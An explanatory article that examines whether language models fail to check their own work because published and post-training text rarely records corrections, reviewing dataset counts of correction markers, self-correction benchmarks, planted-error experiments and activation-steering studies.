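# Whether language models skip checking because their training text leaves it out

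## What does finished text leave out, and why would that matter to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting how existing text continues. Most of that text is finished work, such as articles, textbooks, reference pages and worked solutions. It records what people concluded but seldom the mistakes they made along the way. Some researchers suspect that this omission is why language models state falsehoods fluently and miss their own mistakes.

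A small example shows what finished text can leave out. Suppose a fact-checker needs the year of a BBC radio talk, Peter Medawar's *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). The reprint has 1964 at its head, so she writes 1964. Then she remembers seeing 1963 somewhere, so she looks the talk up in the BBC's *Programme Index* (1964) and finds it under 4 January 1964. She is about to let her date stand when she notices "Second broadcast" at the end of the entry. Only three days of 1964 had passed, so the first broadcast was almost certainly in 1963, though the listing gives no date for it. She crosses out 1964 and prints only "The talk dates from 1963."

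Checking here means noticing an error, correcting it, consulting an outside source or tool, or stating doubt. The fact-checker did all four, but her printed sentence shows none of them. Even the "almost certainly" is gone, though a more scrupulous editor might have kept it. A person can learn the date from that sentence, but not how to find out that a date is wrong.

Medawar's talk was a complaint about this kind of tidying. A biologist and Nobel laureate, he argued that the standard paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of printing false facts. Its order (introduction, previous work, methods, results, discussion) gives the impression that the scientist collected facts with no prior ideas and only afterwards wondered what they meant. In practice, he argued, a scientist begins with a guess and uses it to decide which experiments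 are worth doing and which observations count. If its predictions fail, the scientist has to drop or change the guess. Medawar noted that editors often insist on the conventional form, and that many scientists seem ashamed to admit how their ideas arrived. He proposed moving the discussion to the front, which would put the successful guess back into the paper but still leave out most of the guesses that failed before it.

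Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a simpler reason in *Physics of Language Models* that applies to all kinds of writers. When people spot an error in an article they are writing, they delete the line. They almost always publish "A implies C" rather than "A implies B, oh, I made a mistake, actually A implies C." The paper makes this point in a footnote and gives no count to support it, but anyone who writes can confirm the habit.

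The deleted material contains patterns that a learner could pick up if someone wrote them down. *TEC* (2026), a dataset of people solving problems by trial and error, includes the person's diagnosis of each failed attempt and their plan for the next try. One participant, asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", answered incorrectly, realized they had misread the question, and reached the right answer, Tamara Drasin, on the second attempt. Across 2,946 such reflections, the plans depended on the diagnoses. People who blamed an unreliable source planned to dig deeper 44% of the time, and people who had got the format wrong planned to fix it 57% of the time.

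The problem is starker in mathematics. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, use the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one point of a finite set and turns clockwise until it touches another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The question is whether some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The published proof takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but it opens by choosing a line with about half the points on each side, before the reader can see why. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, such as the convex hull (the outline around the outermost points). Those who succeeded had experimented with the geometry until they saw how the line behaves. The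 proof is easy to find online, but according to Xiang and colleagues, there is little or no discussion of why the convex hull fails.

They write the full route to a solution as

$$q \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow z_K \rightarrow (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

where *q* is the question, each *s* is a step of the printed solution and *a* is the answer. Each *z* is a thought the solver had along the way and left out. Print keeps *q*, the *s* terms and *a*. A model that learns from print therefore has to produce the first step of the windmill proof straight from the question, which amounts to knowing the whole approach before starting. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that all text is like this. For school algebra, they say, the textbook solution pretty much is the way one finds the answer. The gap opens up with difficulty.

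Some of the missing *z* terms are checks, like trying the convex hull and seeing that it fails. Others are ordinary reasoning or background that the writer found too obvious to print, so it is easy to mistake evidence that text omits reasoning for evidence that it omits checking. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed end product of a longer thought process, and they tried to reverse the compression. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the missing background and reasoning into mathematical web pages, then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the result. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw pages. So finished text does leave out something a model can use. But the insertions were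 clean explanations without false starts, and training on a simpler rewrite of the pages as step-by-step reasoning already reached 19.4%. The experiment tested the effect of restoring reasoning, and it leaves open whether restoring checks would also help.

### How a model learns from finished text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which Xiang and colleagues write as

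$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\left[-\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\leq t})\right]$$

Here $y_{\leq t}$ is the text so far, $y_{t+1}$ is the token that actually follows, $p_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gave to that token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training texts. At every position, the lower the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the larger the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

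In the fact-checker's example, training raises the probability of "1963" after "The talk dates from" because that is the date on the page. If the page had wrongly printed 1964, the same procedure would have raised the probability of "1964". The training formula has no term for whether the date is true or how anyone found it out. The same problem arises when the model has just written "1964" and must predict what comes next. In finished text, a date is followed by a full stop and another sentence, and almost never by "no, wait, that was the repeat", so a model that imitates such text faithfully carries on as if the date were right. This mechanism is the basis for suspecting that models skip checking because their training text leaves it out, and it requires no assumption about whether the model "knows" the date is wrong.

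Adding errors to the training text may not solve the problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) points out that a model trained by next-token prediction on records of mistakes and repairs learns to copy both, so it may make a mistake in order to fix it.

Published text is also only part of what a current model learns from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of open models built at the Allen Institute for AI. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web pages and academic PDFs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, interviewed by Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, described this stage as imitating internet documents and said that a random document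 from a leading lab's collection is "total garbage".

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the later stages. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included thinking traces, which record the steps that led to an answer, including the failed ones. So a recent model can be trained on written-out reasoning before anyone has begun turning it into an assistant.

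That last job is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates chosen example responses. Karpathy told Patel he was astonished that a little fine-tuning could turn an autocomplete program into a conversational assistant without wiping out what it knew. But the examples can leave out the same things that finished text does. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, argues that the people who write or choose between model answers strongly prefer polished responses to ones that make an error and fix it. If so, errors and their corrections are removed twice, once when authors publish and again when developers pick examples of good behaviour.

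In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. In Karpathy's account of a mathematics problem, the model makes hundreds of attempts, software compares each result with the known answer, and every token in the successful attempts becomes more likely. Karpathy thinks this is a terrible way to learn, since the wrong steps in a successful attempt are reinforced as much as the right ones. But if an attempt succeeds because the model happened to stop, express doubt and go back, then stopping and going back also become more likely, even if no person wrote down an example. Developers rely heavily on this stage to make reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

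### Three claims under one name

The omission hypothesis is that language models skip checking because the text they learned from leaves it out. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) stated it early and clearly in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They argued that most training data shows the outcome of a decision process but not the process itself, so models never learn to search or backtrack, and one error leads to more. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) similarly contrasts "shortcut learning", in which a model learns from the direct path to an answer, with "journey learning", in which it learns from the whole exploration, including mistakes and repairs.

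Each "so" in that argument is a separate step, and people who find the first one obvious tend to wave the others through. In full, the hypothesis makes three claims:

1. The text omits checking. Published writing rarely shows people noticing errors, correcting them, looking things up or saying that they are unsure.
2. Models therefore do not check. A model trained on such text fails to do these things with its own output, and the gap in the text is the reason.
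3. Hallucination and overconfidence follow. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, and an overconfident model sounds surer than its record of being right would justify. On this claim both happen because the model did not check.

Someone could settle the first claim, that finished text leaves out checking, by counting how often documents include it. Even if that claim is entirely true, the second, that the omission makes models skip checking, could be false. People read the same tidied text and do learn to check. They can also learn from their own crossed-out drafts, and they do some work as they read. Ruan and colleagues describe a person reading a research paper as trying to reconstruct the author's thinking. A model might do some of this too, since predicting text well can require reasoning that never appears on the page. It might also learn to check from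 a small number of examples, or from reinforcement learning, even if most of its training text still leaves checking out.

The second claim, that models do not check, already looks doubtful as a general statement about current systems. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten models as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in this case by typing commands into a computer. Once the agents had a complete candidate solution, they went on to verify it in 99.5% of cases on average. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the final version. Many wrong solutions still got through, because the agents failed to detect the error or detected it and failed to repair it. These models have had a lot of post-training, so the result does not show what pretraining text alone would have taught them. It does show that any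 claim about whether models check should specify the date and kind of model, and should distinguish starting a check from checking well. Tsui draws a related distinction between a model that leaves an error standing because it cannot correct it and one that can correct it but does not, and only the second case looks like a missing habit.

The step to the third claim is weaker still. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. According to the omission hypothesis, the model did this because biographical pages state birthdays without adding "I'm not sure, let me look". Two other explanations also fit. One is missing knowledge: a birthday follows no pattern, so a model that met it once or never in training cannot work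 it out, and will get it wrong however its sources were written. The other is that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to score well end up training them to guess. Either could fully explain the wrong birthdays, even if the first claim is true of every page on the internet.

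## How rare is checking in the text that models learn from?

Few people have counted how often checking appears in training text, and the closest thing to a direct measurement covers only mathematics. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to count four behaviours in each of 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages for training models in mathematics. Two of the behaviours are forms of checking: verification, or testing a result along the way ("Let's verify this result by..."), and backtracking, or dropping an approach on finding that it fails ("This approach won't work because..."). The other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the desired result, are ways of planning.

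The researchers gave Qwen examples of each behaviour to count and averaged the counts per document. They concluded that verification and backtracking "appear infrequently" even in collections chosen for mathematical reasoning, so ordinary pretraining gives a model little exposure to either.

That supports the first claim of the omission hypothesis, but "infrequently" is a long way from "never". If only one page in a thousand contained a correction, a collection of a billion pages would still contain a million of them. Gandhi and colleagues found enough OpenWebMath pages with the four behaviours to make a training set of 8.3 million tokens. (Qwen rewrote the pages first, under instructions to make sure the behaviours appeared, so the set is a poor guide to how the originals read.)

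The count also depends on what Qwen labels as checking. If a textbook solves an equation and then substitutes *x* = 3 back in "to check", Qwen would presumably label that as verification, although the author already knew the answer. It could easily miss a note reading "an earlier version of this page gave the wrong sign", which looks nothing like the example phrases. The four behaviours also leave out looking something up and stating doubt, which are half of checking as defined here. And mathematics is an unusual sample of the web. Its proofs are unusually tidy, but its worked exercises often end with a check, so it is hard to tell whether other subjects would score higher or lower.

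### Places where people check in public

Some kinds of writing keep failed attempts and corrections. A debugging thread typically contains the code that failed, the error message, a suggestion that didn't help and finally one that did. A wiki's edit history preserves deleted sentences, often with the reason for the deletion. A code review includes the programmer's first attempt, the reviewer's objections and the revised version. People discussing a proof online may mention an approach that didn't work.

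Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, give an idea of how much room such writing has. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the tokens, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange another 0.8%. Academic writing and encyclopedia-style articles came to 6.3% between them. So the raw web contains more conversation than scholarship, and anyone who pictures a model learning mainly from polished articles has the proportions wrong. (The largest format of all was the personal blog, at 22.9%.)

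However, a text's format doesn't show whether it contains checking. A comment thread might contain a careful correction or only wedding congratulations. The share of text that contains checking could also be higher than 9.1%, because bloggers sometimes admit mistakes too. Edit histories, code review and proof discussions have no labels of their own among the 24 formats, so these figures don't show their shares.

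Developers rarely train on the raw crawl, and their filters change the mix of text considerably. Wettig and colleagues compared two filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, cut comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 4.4% of the text and raised encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. DCLM-fasttext, which prefers pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raised comment sections and forums to 12.4% and question-and-answer sites from 0.8% to 2.6%. Together, comment sections, forums and question-and-answer sites make up 5.6% of the text under FineWeb-Edu and 15% under DCLM-fasttext. A developer's choice of filter could therefore nearly triple the share of text in which people argue with each other, even if the developer never considered checking.

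Indirect evidence suggests that some checking survives all this. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly pretrained OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, on reasoning with planted errors. Some models explicitly re-examined the reasoning, and did so more as pretraining went on. The researchers were surprised to see this from ordinary web data and left open which documents were responsible. Most of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from a collection that used the DCLM filter, so forums are an obvious candidate, but nobody has shown that they are the cause.

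Doubt is easier to search for than correction because people express it in stock phrases. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a widely used pretraining dataset, for five hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be", and for a set of certainty phrases, such as "I know" and "I'm sure". Surprisingly, hedges were more common in answers than in questions (436 versus 222 per million words), while certainty phrases were more common in questions (280 versus 104).

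Much of that oddity comes from the phrase "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the two rates are nearly identical, at 34.4 and 34.7. The hedging result depends less on a single phrase. Even without "I think", by far the most common hedge, answers contain more than twice as many hedges as questions.

Even so, a hedge often has little to do with doubt. Zhou and colleagues read samples by hand and found that answerers used "I think" to be polite, as in "I think you meant to write...", while askers used "I'm sure" to admit that they were lost ("I'm sure it's a simple error"). Of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, usually as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. These posts give a model plenty of examples of doubtful wording, including in answers, where an assistant would need it, but the wording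 is often a poor guide to how likely the writer is to be wrong.

### Counting "Wait"

The numbers are much starker for the example responses used in post-training. Tsui searched eight post-training datasets for correction markers, words that often open a re-examination: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The table gives the number of markers per example, from the examples with the fewest (1st percentile) to those with the most (99th).

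| Dataset | 1st percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenHermes2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Infinity-Instruct-7M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tulu3-sft-olmo-2-mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 1 | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 14 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

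The first five are ordinary instruction datasets, in which a user asks for something and gets a finished response. At least three-quarters of their examples contain no marker. Reasoning models wrote the responses in Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, where examples without a marker are rare.

The word list can both overcount and undercount self-correction. It includes "But" and "However", which often correct nothing, as in "The battery is large. However, it charges quickly." This makes the zeros more convincing, since almost nothing matched even a loose definition, and the 170 less convincing. The list also misses corrections phrased in other words. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of models following paths through images, had to use different markers for each model. These included "rechecking" and "reconsidering" for GPT-5.4, "need verify" for Kimi-K3, and bold headings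 with words such as "revise" or "mistake" for Gemini 3 Flash. Tsui's list has none of these terms.

Length is a bigger problem, because the table counts markers per example rather than per thousand words. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers in MetaMathQA, an ordinary mathematics dataset, are about 100 tokens each. Reasoning traces are far longer. When Tsui removed examples of more than 1,024 tokens from a sample of Mixture-of-Thoughts, that eliminated most of the mathematical ones. A trace of 5,000 tokens has fifty times as much room for a "But" as an answer of 100. Still, length probably can't explain the whole gap. Based on the table, fifty typical OpenAssistant examples would contain about ten markers in total, well short of 30, let alone 170.

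The median of zero for s1K-1.1 is puzzling because, according to Kou and colleagues, the 1,000 questions in the original s1K were chosen from a pool of 59,000 partly for their long reasoning. Either the reasoning in the later version typically contains none of the seven markers, or the count covered only the finished solutions and not the reasoning traces stored with them. The second explanation seems more likely, and if it is right, the s1K-1.1 row belongs with the ordinary datasets.

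Even when "Wait" does introduce a recheck, the recheck may not correct anything. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) used a model to judge whether each apparent case of backtracking was backtracking at all, and then whether there had been an error to fix. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), GPT-5 sorted the rechecks written by a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and few of them corrected anything. The high counts therefore show that re-examination language is common in reasoning datasets, but they greatly overstate how many errors get fixed. The low counts matter more for the omission hypothesis, because a model that learned to respond from the first five datasets had almost no examples of an assistant stopping to reconsider.

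### Reasoning text enters the training data

The two reasoning datasets also suggest it is becoming less true that training text leaves out checking. OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples, which at 170 markers each comes to roughly 200 million markers. Reasoning models produce this kind of text on request, whereas people never published their second thoughts on that scale in such a convenient form.

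Developers have been moving this material into earlier stages of training. Olmo 3's mid-training data included thinking traces. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added model-written thinking to pretraining documents. This made pretraining about three times as data-efficient, and a model with 3 billion parameters scored over 10% higher on several reasoning tests after post-training. Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* starts from a close version of the omission premise, that pretraining data lacks explicit reasoning traces, and proposes introducing reasoning before post-training. Like the insertions that Ruan and colleagues used, though, added reasoning does not necessarily include checking.

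The training data of the most widely used models is harder to assess because developers seldom publish it. In a 2025 post listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website, Maini noticed that OpenAI models not designed to reason at length had started "thinking out loud", and inferred that the share of reasoning data in their training had risen between June 2023 and August 2025. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning could produce the same habit without any such data.

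The large amount of model-written text on the open web doesn't necessarily make visible checking more common there. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that users usually can't see reasoning traces, except from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. So someone who asks a chatbot for an article and posts the result is posting only the finished text, without the reasoning that produced it. If anything, such pages add to the text that leaves checking out. Traces reach training data mainly because developers deliberately collect them.

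Some developers start reinforcement learning without first training the model on reasoning traces. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Two reasoning models from 2026 can therefore differ greatly in how much written-out checking they saw before reinforcement learning, and users can't tell this from the release date or the label "reasoning model".

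## Can models trained on such text check their work, and do they?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, criticize their answer and write a new one in three separate turns, with no outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning and often did worse after trying, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

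These results don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to recognize their errors or had it and didn't use it. The omission hypothesis can be right only if models have the knowledge but don't use it, since examples of checking won't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Later researchers therefore dropped the general claim that models "cannot" check their work and measured separately whether they can and whether they do.

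### The same error in two places

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to distinguish between models that can't correct an error and models that can but don't. The benchmark puts the same error in two places. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. In one version, Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own turn, as though the model had written it, and the model ends its turn without correcting it. In the other version, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model replies that the answer is 2 and suggests counting blocks. This reply shows that the model had the knowledge to correct the error in its own turn.

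The benchmark has three sets of errors. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions like this one. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 planted in the working. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with real mistakes from solutions that language models wrote. The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's success that disappears when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own answer:

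$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, answered 90.6% of SCLI5 cases correctly when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in the model's own answer. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracies behind that figure and the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

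| Set | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Model's answer plus "Wait" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can mislead when reported without the two accuracies it compares. Llama-3.1-8B has similar blind spots on SCLI5 (0.83) and PRM800K-SC (0.89). On SCLI5 it corrected 79.7% of the user's errors but only 13.6% of its own, so it clearly failed to use what it knew. On PRM800K-SC it corrected 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, so it couldn't correct most of the errors, whoever made them.

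Models also vary widely around that average. On SCLI5, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. On the much harder PRM800K-SC, they corrected 26.3% and 25.4%. Qwen3-14B was therefore far more likely to fix a subtle mistake in a long solution than "1 + 1 = 3". A likelier explanation than a general lack of checking is that "The answer is 3." looks like a complete reply, and models learn from the example replies in their training to stop when a reply is complete.

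### Switching correction on

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words add no new arithmetic, so the models must already have had the ability to correct their errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a second look is always warranted. A model that wrote "Wait" after every answer would also reconsider its correct ones, and in Huang's test reconsidering answers often made them worse. The result therefore doesn't show whether models can tell when a second look is needed.

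Reasoning models have small blind spots, and some are slightly negative, meaning that the model corrected its own errors more often than the user's. The Qwen3 family allows an unusually clean comparison because the same parameters run with and without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own answers with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised the rate from 11.7% to 86.8%. Both modes share the same pretraining text, so an omission there can't by itself explain why one corrects far more errors than the other.

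Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training, where ordinary example responses almost never contain corrections, as the counts of correction markers showed. To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet correction improved on mathematical problems, so the model seems to have learned a general habit rather than mathematical facts.

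Part of that 76.0% comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on those errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on SCLI5 and from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC, which would shrink the blind spot even if self-correction had not improved. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same, the new blind spot on SCLI5 would be 0.22 instead of 0.09. Still, most of the improvement comes from better self-correction. The model went from correcting 13.6% of its own errors to 61.9% on SCLI5, and from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC.

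Tsui calls this causal evidence that the training data produced the blind spot. The evidence shows that adding examples of correction largely removes the problem, which is slightly different from showing that their absence caused it. It also supports only the version of the omission hypothesis that concerns the polished replies used in post-training. A developer who accepted that version could add a few thousand examples of correction to the post-training data and leave the web text unchanged.

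### Why the place of an error matters

Tsui also looked inside two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model reads each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right)$$

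Here each *h* is the list of activations for one error and *N* is the number of errors. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own answer should make its internal state more like the one it would have if the user had written the error. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting three times *d* raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Llama scored 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the subtraction closed over a third of the gap. The same *d*, computed from word problems, also worked on the other two sets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where there was little gap to close. Subtracting five times *d* occasionally made Llama write the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a message.

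"Wait" barely moved either model along *d*, so it must work in some other way. Moving the error to the user's message changes both whose text it is and whether the model's turn is still going on, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two makes the models treat the text differently.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more kinds of label. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's recorded thoughts and asked the model to audit its work. Then they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected none of the 30 wrong mathematical claims when they appeared only in its thoughts, but it rejected 60% when they were repeated as a user's message and 86.7% when they were repeated as a memory entry. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject,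 at least one outside label significantly raised the rejection rate.

But the comparison isn't quite fair. With an outside label, the model saw the claim a second time, which showed it what to check. In the baseline, it had to find the claim itself. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that merely setting the repeated claim apart accounted for some of the rise and the label for the rest. They also counted a correction only when the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. The model often reached the right answer without doing this, so the labels led it to explicitly reject more errors but didn't improve its final answers.

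There is also a mathematical theory of the blind spot, though it doesn't hold up. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, define a quantity ρ that describes whether a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or fades as the text continues. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its effect on the internal state exceeds

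$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would pass it. The formula therefore gives no useful prediction in the only cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is "vacuous" there, yet it explains the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which, by its own theorem, there is no blind spot.

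The paper also gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but their individual rates (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The 64.5% figure comes from Tsui, who tested a different set of 14 models. The theory tries to explain why *generating* a token hides the error in it, but in Tsui's main experiment the model doesn't generate the error in either version.

### What pretraining alone provides

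All of these models had been through post-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, from Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies of the models saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each checkpoint six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, along with reasoning that contained an error, and added "Wait," at the end. One early checkpoint with 7 billion parameters, trained on 198 billion tokens, continued after "Wait," with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

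When models were given faulty reasoning they hadn't written, they recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, though a single recovery among hundreds of problems was enough to count. Accuracy rose with pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used averaged 0.76. So models can learn to recover from errors by predicting ordinary text, even if that text omits some checking.

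The trigger word did a lot of the work, however. In a follow-up on word problems, the researchers compared "Wait," with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy after "Wait," followed a simple mixture:

$$a_{\text{Wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{silent}}$$

Here *e* is the share of replies that explicitly re-examine the reasoning, $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{silent}}$ is the rate at which a model with no trigger reaches the right answer without mentioning an error. When "Wait," led a model to re-examine the reasoning, the model did about as well as if it had been told there was a mistake; otherwise, the word made no difference. Later checkpoints had a higher *e*. They also recovered more often than earlier ones even with no trigger, but without mentioning an error.

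Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a pretrained model reconsiders unprompted. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on about 0.6% of the problems in MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH, or about three problems. A version fine-tuned on reasoning traces did so on almost all 500. When the researchers gave the pretrained model the start of a trace from the fine-tuned one, cut off just before the fine-tuned model wrote "wait", the pretrained model reconsidered 18.6% of the time.

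Zhu and colleagues conclude that models already have the ability after pretraining but rarely use it. The OLMo 2 results fit that conclusion, though the 18.6% could have another explanation. The borrowed traces are in a chatty style ("Okay, so I need to..."), and a good predictor of text might continue that style with a "wait" whether or not it had detected an error. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. When they strengthened the pattern of activations that usually comes before "wait", Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 rose from about 45% to about 57%. Its answers also became about twice as long, so some of the gain may come from extra working rather than checking.

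### Recovering without a word

Silver and colleagues tested whether models recover from errors without a trigger. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used a separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, to plant an error in it, and let the original model finish. In one case, after apparently writing that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate, Llama 3.3 70B continued, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate". All seven models solved at least 87% of the word problems in GSM8K when no error was planted. After an error was planted, the three smallest solved 9% to 12%, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B solved a little over 40%, and the reasoning model R1 solved 89.3%.

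QwQ, the other reasoning model, solved 66.4% when it had written the opening itself but only 24.0% when another model had. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ questioned itself as usual only if the preceding text was in the right style. For QwQ at least, checking seems to be part of a writing style, so the chatty openings that Zhu and colleagues borrowed look more important.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on Gemma-2-9B. They took problems the model had solved, changed a single number or operation in one step, cut off everything after that step and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the planted error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, whereas the larger Gemma 2 27B had failed nearly 90% of the time in the test by Silver and colleagues. Silver and colleagues also altered key phrases early in the working, which may explain the gap, but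 it's hard to be sure. Recovery rates in these tests depend on how the errors are planted as well as on the model.

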